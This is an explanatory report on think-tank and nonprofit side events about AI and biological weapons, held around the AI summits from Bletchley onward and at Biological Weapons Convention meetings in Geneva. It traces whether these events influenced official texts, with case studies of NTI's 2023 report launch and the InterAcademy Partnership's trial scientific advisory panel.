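# Nonprofit side events on AI and biology at AI summits and Biological Weapons Convention meetings

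## The two series of meetings, and how a subject reaches their agendas

Since 2023, think tanks and health-security centres have held talks, panels and workshops on artificial intelligence and biological weapons alongside two series of international meetings. One series is held under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. The countries bound by the treaty, called States parties, meet in Geneva. The other series is the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Side events cannot make decisions, but their organisers hope that the people who can will take up their subject. It is hard to tell whether they have succeeded, because a crowded panel on AI and biology may have brought the subject to officials' attention, or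 may have drawn its crowd because officials had already chosen the subject.

The worry behind these events concerns two kinds of software, which Sandbrink (2023) distinguished in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from text and answer questions in ordinary words. The fear is that they could help people use existing knowledge that they now lack the training to apply. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological parts, and they might extend what experts can make. Sandbrink called many of these risks speculative and asked for better evidence. By August 2026 the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, was less tentative. It told delegates that the most advanced models were beginning to lower barriers to misuse, in a briefing notice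 on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page for that month's BWC session. The two kinds of software also call for different policies. A few large companies build the leading language models, and a government can ask those companies to test them. In 2023, university groups and firms were often releasing design tools openly, so there is no similarly small group of developers for a government to approach.

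### What the treaty bans, and why it has no inspectors

Article I of the BWC obliges States parties never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Specialists call this test the general purpose criterion, and the article uses it instead of a list of forbidden germs. The article also bans weapons and equipment meant to deliver such agents or toxins. In CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from Geneva, Richard Guthrie describes the criterion as a presumption: everything relevant to the treaty is prohibited unless the holder has a permitted purpose for it and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A vaccine laboratory may keep a small stock of a dangerous microbe, but keeping far more than any vaccine work could explain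 puts the country in breach.

The ban depends on an agent's purpose, so it already covers agents that nobody has invented yet. At the states parties' Seventh Review Conference (2011), a committee text reaffirmed that Article I covers every new development in biology and in any other science relevant to the BWC. Even without amendment, the treaty therefore bans biological weapons designed with the help of AI. But it provides no way to detect such weapons or to get scientific advice about the tools that might produce them. Most of the useful requests that side-event organisers can make concern these two gaps.

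The purpose test also helps to explain why compliance is so hard to check. Much of the equipment in a weapons programme could also be used in a vaccine plant, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intends to do with it. The 1972 treaty has no verification system. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a legally binding protocol that would have added one, but the talks stopped in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Since then, States parties have relied largely on confidence-building measures, which are yearly declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks that no inspector verifies. The treaty's permanent staff is the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small secretariat inside UNODA. Verification is still the most contentious subject in Geneva. In February 2026, CBW Events recorded delegations disagreeing about which articles a future system should cover and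 whether it should include measures that are not legally binding.

### The Working Group

Only a Review Conference, held roughly every five years, can adopt a large package of new measures. The ninth ran from 28 November to 16 December 2022, and its *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (BWC Ninth Review Conference, 2022) lists 137 delegations and 48 non-governmental organisations and research institutes. *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* (Mackby and Katakam, 2023) describes three weeks of debate and late-night meetings, at the end of which the delegates agreed to set up a Working Group on strengthening the treaty. They reached agreement through what *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023) calls "consensus by deletion", removing many substantive passages, and "consensus by deferral", leaving the hard decisions to the new group.

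The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reprints the mandate. It names seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance in the peaceful uses of biology;
- scientific and technological developments;
- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national implementation;
- assistance, response and preparedness, for the case of a biological attack;
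- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements.

The group's mandate also includes recommending how to set up two standing arrangements. One is for cooperation and assistance. The other, the science and technology advisory mechanism, would review science and advise States parties on it.

AI is not one of the seven topics. The conference fixed them sixteen days after the release of ChatGPT, and the Working Group adopted its own agenda in March 2023, eight months before the first AI summit. So no side event has changed the Geneva agenda itself, and none could have done so without reopening a mandate that took three weeks to agree. An event could still have changed what delegates said and wrote under the existing headings. AI fits most obviously under scientific developments, and also under compliance and verification.

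The group decides by consensus, which means that a text passes only if no State party objects. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, its chair since August 2024, describes consensus as a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with. Some delegates said in February 2026 that the rule in effect gives each state a veto. Delegations accept individual paragraphs provisionally, or *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later agree to the whole document. If the whole document fails, they are not bound by the paragraphs they accepted.

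The agreed text may therefore not show how much influence side events had. It may leave out AI because one delegation objected, even if a hundred others were persuaded. A vague sentence about new technologies may be what remains of a more specific one.

The Review Conference gave the group fifteen days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, sixty in all, and urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but it did not. The group met in February and August 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), five working days remained after the August session, and most of a draft report had been provisionally agreed. Those five days are the tenth session, which UNODA lists for 7 to 11 December 2026 at the UN's Palais des Nations in Geneva. The annual Meeting of States Parties follows on 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due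 in 2027.

Any report the group adopts is a set of recommendations. The States parties decide what to do with them at the Review Conference, or at a special conference if they call one sooner. Meyer warned delegates in August that a measure that only starts a new process in 2027 might have to wait until the Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032, to take effect.

### The AI summits

No treaty governs the AI summits, and they have no common rules of procedure. A government offers to host, invites whom it likes and writes the programme. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and Britain together held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. France, with India as co-chair, held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The hosts dropped the word "safety" from the title after the first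 meeting and did not need any other government's consent to do so.

Governments that attend an AI summit may sign a declaration at the end. These declarations are political and create no legal duty, and a government that ignores one faces embarrassment at most. Advocates who want biological risk on the programme can approach a ministry in the host country, which can add it with very little formal process, but the next host may drop the subject a year later. At BWC meetings in Geneva, advocates need every delegation to accept a subject, but once accepted it can stay in the texts for decades.

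### Side events

*Seventh Session of the Working Group* (2025), the BWC Implementation Support Unit's practical guide to the December 2025 meetings in Geneva, sets out the rules for side events. The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) asked organisers to fill in an online form by 12 November, just under four weeks before the opening. It then reviewed the requests and passed them to the meetings' office-holders for approval. Nonprofits also had to register their representatives by letter, and those new to the BWC had to describe their work and any past dealings with the UN on disarmament.

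The session's public web page lists approved events, usually with their organisers, speakers, room, time and a description. The organisers include governments, UN bodies, universities, think tanks and nonprofits, and some hold events jointly. At the August 2026 session, for example, Panama and Peru held one with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American university centre. Events do not have to take place in the Palais des Nations to be listed. When renovations closed it to side events in November 2021, UNODA still listed those held online or elsewhere in the city.

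Side events typically run from 13:15 to 14:45 in a room at the Palais, such as Room IX. The morning sitting ends at 13:00 and the afternoon one starts at 15:00, so side events compete with lunch, and often with each other, since two commonly run at the same hour. Most of the listings for December 2024 mention light refreshments. The audience is made up of delegates, UN staff, visiting experts and people from other nonprofits who have a badge for the meeting and are free at that time. CBW Events noted in August 2026 that a number of delegations had just one person available most of the time. That person can attend one panel at most, and may well need the break to call their capital.

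UNODA's listings of side events give a rough measure of how the subject has grown. The page for the two-week session of December 2024 lists twenty side events, none with AI in its title, though two mention it in their descriptions. The page for the one-week session of August 2026 lists twelve, three of them with AI in the title. Nonprofits were responsible for only part of that growth. The United States and Germany held one of the three events, UNODA co-organised another with the nonprofit AI Safety Asia, and the Simon Institute, also a nonprofit, held the third, a briefing, on its own.

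A side event produces nothing that the meeting has to consider. Nonprofits may attend public sessions, but private meetings are for States parties only, and in August 2026 much of the bargaining took place in small closed groups. The right to submit a working paper, the usual way to make a proposal, belongs to States parties. The 2025 draft report of the BWC Working Group lists the group's sources as working papers, statements and presentations by States parties, and briefings by intergovernmental organisations. Side events are not on the list. An idea from a side event enters the official record only when a government, the chair or an invited international body introduces it.

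The summits have no equivalent rulebook. Anyone can hire a hall in the host city that week and call the gathering a summit event, and each summit's host decides which outside events, if any, to list officially. The audience may be officials with summit badges or other nonprofits, and the programme seldom shows which. A private event with government staff can leave less public record than a poorly attended panel. None of these events can itself add a line to the summit's declaration. Officials have usually settled most of the wording before ministers arrive, so an event in summit week is generally too late to affect it. Whatever the organisers did in the months before would matter more.

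### Telling influence from coincidence

This report measures how much official attention a subject received, using five levels, and separately assesses whether the side event had anything to do with it.

| Degree | In Geneva | At an AI summit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Programme listing | A notice on the session's web page | An entry in the host's programme or list of events |
| 2. Chair's remark | A comment or summary by the chair of the meeting | A speech or summary by the host |
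| 3. State's statement or working paper | A government raises the subject in its own name | A government does so in a speech or pledge |
| 4. Agreed text | A paragraph accepted by consensus | A line in the declaration |
| 5. Standing body | A permanent arrangement, such as the proposed science and technology advisory mechanism | A lasting institution or network with the subject in its remit |

The order follows the level of commitment involved. A listing takes little, since the organisers supply the event and the office-holders only approve it. A chair can speak without anyone's consent, as Meyer did when he opened the August 2026 session by pointing to recent reports of AI-designed viruses and the "new security challenges" they bring. A statement or working paper commits one government, though sometimes to very little. CBW Events counted 44 working papers at the Meeting of States Parties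 in December 2025, and many such papers have no further effect. Agreed text needs the consent of every delegation in Geneva, or of every government that signs at a summit, and in Geneva it matters whether the agreement is final or still *ad referendum*. A standing body has staff, a budget or at least a calendar, so the subject comes back without anyone having to campaign for it again.

None of this says who was responsible. Four checks bear on that.

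An event cannot have caused a text that officials had already drafted, so the first thing to check is whether the event came before the drafting. The drafting date is often earlier than the publication date and harder to find.

The next check is matching wording. A shared phrase is good evidence if it is odd or very specific, but close to worthless if it is common in the field, like "risks and opportunities".

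Acknowledgement means that an official source credits the event or its organisers. An organiser's claim of success does not count, and a diplomat's thanks from the podium may be only a courtesy.

Finally, something other than the side event may explain why a government took up a subject. The government may have had a policy on it before the event, or a news story may have caused widespread alarm in the same month. The expert on the panel may also have been advising the delegation, in which case the panel was one of several channels of influence and perhaps the least important.

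An invented case shows how the checks work together. Suppose that a think tank holds a lunchtime panel in Geneva in August and proposes that States parties send each other a "yearly letter" on how they test AI models for biological risk. In December a small country submits a working paper that proposes such a letter, so the subject has reached the third degree. The paper credits nobody, but the timing fits and the wording is a strong match, because a diplomat who hadn't seen the panel's proposal would have written "annual report". A search for rival explanations then turns up a June speech in which the country's foreign minister promised to raise AI at the December session. It is reasonable to conclude that the government chose the subject before the panel met and that the panel probably supplied the proposal. Without the unusual phrase, there would be no good reason to credit the panel with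 even the proposal.

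## The Bletchley Park summit, 2023: a report launch at the AI Fringe

On 30 October 2023, two days before ministers gathered at Bletchley Park, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) launched a report on AI and biology at a hotel in central London. NTI is a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and its biology programme, NTI | bio, has since run several similar events. The launch was part of the AI Fringe, a programme of public events in London and elsewhere in the UK around the time of the summit. The British government had released its plans for the summit in stages, so it is fairly clear from the dates how much officials had already decided by that afternoon.

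### The launch and the report

NTI's invitation, *Report Launch*, listed coffee at the Kimpton Fitzroy in Russell Square, an hour-long panel streamed live on YouTube, and a reception. It listed three speakers: James Diggans, distinguished scientist for bioinformatics and biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA; Antonia Paterson, science manager for responsible development at Google DeepMind; and Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, one of the report's authors. None of them spoke for a government. The panel was unlikely to criticize the report harshly, since Diggans and some of Paterson's colleagues had reviewed it before publication.

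*The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 30 specialists in AI, biosecurity, bioscience, biotechnology and the governance of new technologies. Interviews were a reasonable method when there was little experimental evidence, but they record what specialists expect and cannot measure how much a chatbot would help somebody trying to make a weapon.

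The specialists disagreed about how large the risk was and which tools contributed most to it. The authors were fairly cautious in their claims about language models. A chatbot could tell a malicious beginner about dangerous pathogens and ways to obtain them, but the beginner would still need money, equipment, materials and practical laboratory skills. The authors thought the models of 2023 were unlikely to design toxins or pathogens that were missing from the published literature.

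Biological design tools might eventually do so, and some of the results could be more harmful than anything likely to evolve naturally. But using these tools still took expertise, and it was unclear whether they would ever reliably design something as complex as a pathogen. The report also covered automated science, in which AI takes over steps such as planning experiments and running them with laboratory robots. Some chemistry research was already automated from start to finish, but biologists could automate only parts of theirs.

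The report ends its summary with six recommendations:

- AI developers and biosecurity experts should form an international "AI-Bio Forum" to develop safeguards for AI models, identify new biological risks and set norms.
- National governments should find faster ways to govern the technology, for instance by streamlining their rule-making, writing policy jointly with outside AI experts or empowering non-governmental bodies.
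- Developers should adopt the most promising existing safeguards at scale. These include testing models for dangerous capabilities, letting users report hazards, blocking harmful outputs and controlling who has access.
- Developers and biosecurity experts should study safeguards that remain unproven, such as restricting access to biological design tools, computing power or data.
- Governments should strengthen controls at the point where a digital design becomes a physical object, including by legally requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders.
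- Governments, development banks and other funders should spend much more on pandemic preparedness, including AI tools for early detection.

The fifth recommendation is the most concrete. Anyone who designs a dangerous protein on a computer still has to obtain DNA that encodes it, and many people would buy it from a commercial supplier. In 2023 many suppliers voluntarily checked orders for similarity to the DNA of known pathogens and toxins. An AI-designed sequence might do the same harm without being similar, so Carter and colleagues wanted new software to judge a sequence by what it is likely to do. They also wanted contract laboratories and other suppliers of research services to check that their customers were legitimate.

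The University of Birmingham's publicity was blunter than the report. Its headline, *AI could be used to develop bioweapons if not regulated urgently*, made regulation the main demand, although most of the six recommendations concern shared practice, research and money at least as much as law. The National (2023), an Emirati newspaper, covered the six recommendations on 1 November, as the summit opened, which was too late to affect the preparations.

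Of the six requests, the forum was best suited to a summit because a host government could have offered to convene it. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* continues the idea, and NTI also presented the report's themes in Geneva.

### A seat at the summit

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, was represented at the summit itself, which the hosts had limited to around 100 participants. Its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, attended the first day, according to CLTR's *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*. CLTR's head of biosecurity, Cassidy Nelson, spoke on a Fringe panel about the risks of AI-enabled biotechnology. She and a colleague, Sophie Rose, also took part in a workshop run by the Royal Society and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry in charge of the summit.

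The Centre's staff were pleased with most of what they saw. They called the Bletchley Declaration real, if high-level, progress, and thought that having American and Chinese officials on one stage was a considerable accomplishment. They also welcomed the companies' publication of their safety policies, the plans for AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models) in Britain and the United States, and the promise of further summits. The Centre held a roundtable of its own before the next summit, in Seoul.

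The Centre's main criticism was the lack of regulation. Governments were still asking companies what safe development looked like, when the Centre wanted governments to decide that and tell the companies. It wanted the next summit to discuss specific regulatory proposals and Britain to consult civil society more widely when scrutinising the companies. Its staff also reported a technical concern from the discussions that tests of AI models can miss dangers nobody has thought of, because they work best when testers know exactly what they are looking for. These criticisms did not include neglect of biology at the summit.

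That is less surprising than it may seem, because biological misuse was already on the summit's agenda, which many people thought too narrow. The organisers of the Fringe meant it to broaden the conversation, and its events covered climate change, the future of work and the verification of online content. Some people regarded it as a rival to the summit. An advocate for workers' rights had reason to use the Fringe to demand a place on the summit's programme, but NTI and the Centre could use it only to influence what governments did about a subject they had already accepted.

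### What officials had decided before the launch

The British government announced the summit's scope five weeks before NTI's event. In the introduction to its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, it wrote that the meeting would focus on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the best then available, and on two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Its first example of misuse was a bad actor who gets help from AI "in biological or cyber-attacks".

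The introduction's words on biological attacks very probably date from September. The UK government dates the introduction to 25 September, with updates until 31 October, but the updates it describes are minor, such as adding a list of attendees. A PDF version, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has the same words on biological attacks. Even if those words were added later, biological risks were already in the summit programme, which the government published on 16 October, two weeks before the launch. The first roundtable on it was about the misuse of frontier AI, "including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity".

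On 26 October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that mishandling the technology "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". He also announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine new models. In its later summary of the events before the summit, the UK government listed biosecurity among the extreme risks that the institute would explore. Biology therefore entered the remit of a lasting institution, the highest of the five degrees of official attention, four days before NTI's panel met.

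At the launch, NTI did not claim to have brought this about. Its press release, *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, quoted Jaime Yassif, a co-author of the report and the vice president in charge of NTI's biology programme. She was "encouraged by the agenda set forth" for the summit and welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same day. She noted that both the agenda and the order had important biosecurity elements, and added that the work of putting safeguards in place would begin after the week's discussions.

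### What the summit said about biology

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's minister for innovation, science and industry, chaired the roundtable on misuse. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarizes the discussion. Britain published this collection of notes as chair of the summit and stated that they were not its own policy. According to the summary, GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out attacks, including by designing biological or chemical weapons, and the risk would grow as models became more capable and easier to obtain. Companies had begun to add safeguards, but governments needed to act too, especially on testing.

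This was firmer than the evidence that the UK government, the summit's host, had published six days earlier. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* said it was still unclear whether frontier AI gave a would-be attacker anything beyond what a web search could provide, because studies had not yet controlled for that. The roundtable's summary does not include this reservation or mention biological design tools, although the discussion paper's diagram of the summit's scope included specialised models with dangerous capabilities and gave AI for bioengineering as the example.

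In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, and New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration refers to biological risk only once: "We are especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", where "such risks" means deliberate misuse and loss of control. In the next sentence, the governments warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of AI models, without singling out biology. The declaration does not mention the BWC or weapons of any kind. The governments promised to keep cooperating on frontier AI through future summits and "existing international fora", which could include the BWC, but they did not commit to raising AI there.

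Still, China and the United States both accepted the sentence, and advocates could quote it to either government afterwards. The sentence did little to meet NTI's requests. Neither the declaration nor the roundtable summary includes an AI-Bio Forum, screening of DNA orders or money for pandemic preparedness. Both do call for testing AI models, but Britain had already announced an institute for that purpose. A different roundtable, on national policy, concluded that governance should be "rapid, agile and innovative". This doesn't suggest a link to NTI's request for a "more agile" approach, because the word is so common in technology policy.

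### The case for earlier influence

The evidence of influence is much stronger for the report than for its launch, because British officials were using the report before it came out. The government's discussion paper of 26 October has a section on the misuse of science with sixteen footnotes. Six of them cite NTI's report, marked "forthcoming", and five of those six cite no other source. Officials must have seen a draft, or at least a detailed account of the findings. NTI states on its web page for the report, by Carter and her co-authors, that the work "helped inform" the discussion paper, and the footnotes support this.

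Officials cited NTI when they wrote that experts disagree about the size of the risk and that significant barriers remain to novel laboratory work. Carter and colleagues make both points in similar terms. These are two of the most cautious statements in the section, so NTI may have made the government's account of biological risk more careful. Officials cited other sources for more worrying claims, such as that models can already help design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The section's note on biological design tools cites Sandbrink's paper, published earlier in 2023. Researchers outside government thus supplied a good part of the evidence and some of the vocabulary in Britain's briefing for its guests.

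None of this shows that nonprofits put biology on the agenda. The introduction that set the summit's scope came out on 25 September, a month before the discussion paper, so a nonprofit would have had to reach officials before then to affect that choice. There was an opportunity to do so, because Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened formal consultations in early September and hosted a roundtable with civil society groups. The government later counted 24 events in the run-up to the summit, including at least one roundtable with think tanks, and wrote that the views expressed had "helped shape the conversation".

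The government's summary of those views gives little sign that participants raised biology. They raised deepfakes, disinformation, fraud, bias and job losses, and "broadly agreed" with the frontier AI risks that the summit was already going to address. Biosecurity appears only near the end, where officials describe the new institute's work. The summary covers many meetings and leaves out a good deal, so someone may well have raised biosecurity in private, but this evidence suggests that participants were mostly responding to an agenda officials had drawn up.

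The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had closer contact with officials than a consultation usually allows. Its staff contributed to and reviewed parts of *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a government report on good practice for AI companies, and by the time the Centre published its reflections, Whittlestone was spending one day a week at the ministry. But the parts of the report that the Centre mentions cover how companies share information and manage risk in general, and Whittlestone's job at the ministry was to advise on regulation. The workshop that Nelson and Rose attended may have been the Royal Society's official event on AI risks across the sciences, held on 25 October, nine days after biosecurity appeared on the summit programme.

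The government also had its own reasons to worry about biological weapons. The press release for Sunak's speech, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, lists intelligence assessments among the discussion paper's sources. The Independent's *Rishi Sunak delivers speech on AI* describes a second analysis, released that day by the Government Office for Science, that included bioweapons development among the terrorist capabilities AI might enhance. When officials wrote in the discussion paper that AI would lower the barriers for "less sophisticated threat actors", they cited the government's annex on security risks, not NTI. Champagne's summary has nearly the same phrase. Security analysts often use it, so it is weak evidence of a source, but if anything it suggests the government's analysis.

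British officials probably had their own reasons for including biological misuse and then used nonprofit and academic work for the detail. The introduction of 25 September contains no credit for the choice of subjects, so someone outside government may have suggested the topic earlier. A submission to Donelan's ministry dated August or early September, or a draft of the introduction with a think tank's comments, would be far better evidence of this than anything that happened at the Fringe.

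## A trial science panel for the Biological Weapons Convention, 2023–2024

On 14 November 2023, twelve days after the Bletchley summit closed, the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) held the first of two meetings that simulated a scientific advisory body for the BWC. The IAP is a network of about 150 academies of science, medicine and engineering. It ran the exercise with the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine and chose AI in the life sciences as the topic.

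States parties had already agreed in December 2022 to work towards a science and technology advisory mechanism, and the organisers of the exercise wanted to help delegates decide how to build it. They wrote in an InterAcademy Partnership press release, *IAP Convening Global Biosecurity Experts in Trieste*, that no State party had openly opposed an advisory body but that questions remained about its structure.

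### Why the organisers tested a hybrid

Most past proposals for a scientific advisory body followed one of two models, according to CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024). In an "open" body, any State party can send experts. This connects the work to national governments, which would probably pay their own experts' costs. A "selected" body is a small panel whose members meet set criteria. It can take up a new issue quickly and study it in depth, as the Scientific Advisory Board of the chemical weapons treaty does. But it would probably need central funding, and countries without a member may feel they have no voice.

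In a hybrid, the open forum gathers information and identifies the important questions, and the small group studies them. The idea was several years old by 2023. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had published a study of the options in 2021, and the IAP drew on that work and on States parties' own papers. The organisers first planned a single meeting, but then realised they needed two to test a hybrid properly.

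### The online meetings, November 2023

The open forum met by video in two three-hour sessions on the same day, in the morning and afternoon Central European Time, so that people in distant time zones could join one. More than 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*. Participation was by invitation only, although the body the forum imitated would be open to every State party. The meeting was held in English under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

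The InterAcademy Partnership's agenda, *Virtual Meeting on a Scientific Advisory Body* (2023), gave each session 35 minutes on the benefits of AI for biosecurity, 35 on the risks and 35 on choosing the question for the small group. Kavita Berger of the US National Academies introduced the biotechnology in both sessions. Tshilidzi Marwala, an AI engineer and the rector of the United Nations University, introduced AI in the morning, and Nicole Wheeler did so in the afternoon. Wheeler had sat on NTI's panel in London two weeks earlier.

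### Trieste, February 2024

The small group met in Trieste, Italy, from the afternoon of 26 February 2024 to 28 February. It had 38 participants from 32 countries, and the organisers invited another 20 people to observe online.

The organisers chose the participants themselves. They looked for life scientists through the national academies and other contacts, and accepted suggestions from States parties. The InterAcademy Partnership's procedural report, *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), explains that scientific credentials counted for more than nationality. The organisers balanced the group by gender, career stage and region, using the UN's five regional groups instead of the BWC's traditional ones. Participants wore personal name tags as a reminder that they did not represent states.

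The officers were less detached from the project. Peter McGrath, the IAP's coordinator, chaired the meeting, and Berger was one of four vice-chairs. Another vice-chair, Peter Babigumira Ahabwe of Uganda, was also the Friend of the Chair on science and technology, appointed by the chair of the real Working Group to lead consultations on that topic. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP) had listed him in that role during the Working Group's August 2023 session. His participation linked the exercise directly to the negotiation, but it somewhat weakened the separation of scientific advice from diplomacy that the organisers wanted to demonstrate.

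The panel began with three briefings. It then split into two groups, and each considered how AI might help or harm security and international cooperation under the BWC. That night Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, who played the science adviser, drafted a report. On the second day the participants went through his draft, asked for changes and accepted a preliminary version. The organisers estimated that an established board would need about a month to do the same work.

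The InterAcademy Partnership's draft agenda, *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body*, set aside a coffee break for informal talks on points of disagreement. In the finished text, *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, the panel mostly dealt with disagreement by recording opposing points and making no recommendations. In one paragraph, the panel says AI narrows the gap between rich and poor countries by making information easier to share. In a later paragraph, it says AI widens the gap because using the tools well takes money and skill, and notes that the first discussion had left out these requirements.

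The participants informally endorsed the text as an accurate record of their discussion, a much weaker commitment than agreeing with every point in it. This also left untested how a panel should record dissent. When the Working Group discussed the real mechanism in August 2024, delegates put more emphasis than before on including minority opinions in its reports. At a dialogue that UNIDIR (2026) held on the mechanism's design, speakers with experience of other advisory boards also recommended recording dissent openly. The Trieste text seldom shows how many participants held a view and never identifies them, so a government often could not tell whether a warning came from one participant or thirty.

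### What the panel concluded about AI

Participants considered AI-assisted protein design the risk most immediately relevant to the BWC. The tools that help chemists find new drugs might also help someone design highly toxic proteins, or infectious ones such as prions. Participants also raised the possibility that someone could use AI to alter a known pathogen so that it could cross between species, or to hide illicit work.

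The participants heavily qualified these fears. Wheeler presented the results of the NTI report in Trieste, and they stressed the same practical limits, in laboratory work and in designing anything as complex as a virus. They also knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI, and some worried that excitement about AI would distract governments from older and more probable threats. Few experts were briefing officials on this subject at the time, and the draft agenda had listed Jonas Sandbrink, by then at Britain's AI Safety Institute, as an invited speaker.

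Disinformation received more attention than it usually does in discussions of AI and biology. Participants expected that AI could produce research papers with false data. Such papers might mislead governments during an outbreak or weaken their confidence that other countries were complying with the treaty.

The benefits they listed included screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early, developing vaccines and tracing the source of an attack. Two were specific to the BWC. AI could help review and summarise States parties' yearly declarations if they agreed to put them in a shared digital space. It might also pick out suspicious patterns in purchases and publications, although participants warned that this could intrude on privacy and probably wouldn't reveal anyone's intentions. That is a serious limitation because the treaty's ban depends on purpose.

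The panel suggested three ways a future advisory body could continue the work. The body could review trends in AI continuously, perhaps as a standing agenda item. It could help prepare a primer for States parties on what AI tools can and cannot do with biological data. It could also set up a temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists to study protein design.

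Participants expected the issues they raised to stay relevant for at least five years, but some of the technical limits did not last that long. By August 2026 the Working Group's chair was citing reports of AI-designed viruses. The panel had foreseen that such limits might ease, and how quickly this one did is a good argument for continuous review rather than relying on a single report.

### What the organisers concluded about the procedure

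The organisers evaluated their own exercise and found "compelling evidence" that a hybrid body was feasible and beneficial. They rejected the idea that it was only a political compromise. They thought the large meeting had refined the subject and the small one had examined it in depth. They advised States parties to set clear rules for selecting members and topics, to balance openness with the protection of sensitive information, and to plan how to explain the body's work to governments and the public. Participants also wanted the freedom to set up temporary groups on particular subjects.

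The exercise shows that a network of academies can assemble a varied group of scientists and get an agreed text out of them in two days. An Iranian rapporteur and an American science adviser served on the same panel. It is less clear whether the two-stage design helped. The November meeting was supposed to narrow the initial topic, the benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity, but by February the topic had widened to include international cooperation. According to the Trieste report, its group discussions raised many of the same issues as the online meeting. The organisers took this overlap as a sign of the subject's breadth, but it could equally mean that the second stage added little, and they had no single-stage meeting to compare it with.

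Their advice about membership was sensible but not distinctive. An expert group of the International Science Council (2025) also called for broad geographic diversity and gender balance in a BWC advisory body, and delegates in Geneva had been asking for both.

### AI as the test subject

The organisers chose AI because interest in machine learning had surged in 2023. The topic was also a demanding test of recruitment, since no single discipline covers both virology and language models. The trial also gave delegates a nine-page account of AI written for the BWC, covering both the tools' limits and their dangers, which few of them would have had time to assemble themselves.

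Delegates were deciding how to set up the mechanism, not what to think about AI. According to CBW Events, the questions still open in August 2024 included how to appoint members, who would oversee the mechanism, how it would relate to the annual Meeting of States Parties and who would pay for it. The exercise did little to answer these questions because the IAP and the National Academies appointed the panel, oversaw it and arranged the meeting, so no governments had to agree on a budget or a list of names. The IAP and the National Academies also chose the topic themselves, although they had listed topic selection among the procedures they meant to study.

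AI was probably an easy subject politically, too. No country had been accused of using it to make a biological weapon, so participants could discuss the risks without defending anybody. Official BWC meetings are often tenser. In December 2024, delegates raised points of order when a discussion of the yearly declarations turned to Russian allegations about Ukraine. A standing panel would eventually have to examine a technology at the centre of such a dispute. Governments might then press their nationals on the panel to change the text, and name tags would give those members little protection. The participants in Trieste faced no such pressure, because their report had no official standing and committed no government to anything.

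### The presentation in Geneva

The negotiators received the results well before the side event. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Releases Meeting Report* describes a webinar on 25 April 2024, organised with UNIDIR and the Friends of the Chair, where the IAP's executive director, Ourania Kosti, presented the exercise. A Brazilian diplomat opened the webinar and Ahabwe closed it.

The side event took place on 11 December 2024, during the Working Group's fifth session. UNODA listed it for 13:15, at the same time as an NTI panel on discouraging states from seeking biological weapons. The InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC*, a short news item, counted 26 people in the room, from countries including Australia, China, India and Pakistan, and more than 50 online. McGrath moderated. Two of the three speakers, Ahabwe and Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, were Friends of the Chair on science and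 technology. The third, María Garzón Maceda of UNIDIR, described the history of the proposals. Representatives of Iran and Pakistan asked about the role of an advisory body and the difficulties it would face. By then, AI had become a minor part of the presentation. According to UNODA's description of the event, the exercise had used AI "due to its topicality".

The event came too late to shape the basic design. The Working Group had held its scheduled discussion of the mechanism the day before, on a draft Meyer had circulated the previous weekend. That draft already contained a hybrid, with a review group for all States parties and a reporting committee of 25 experts. Talks on the draft collapsed the night after the side event, when Russia objected.

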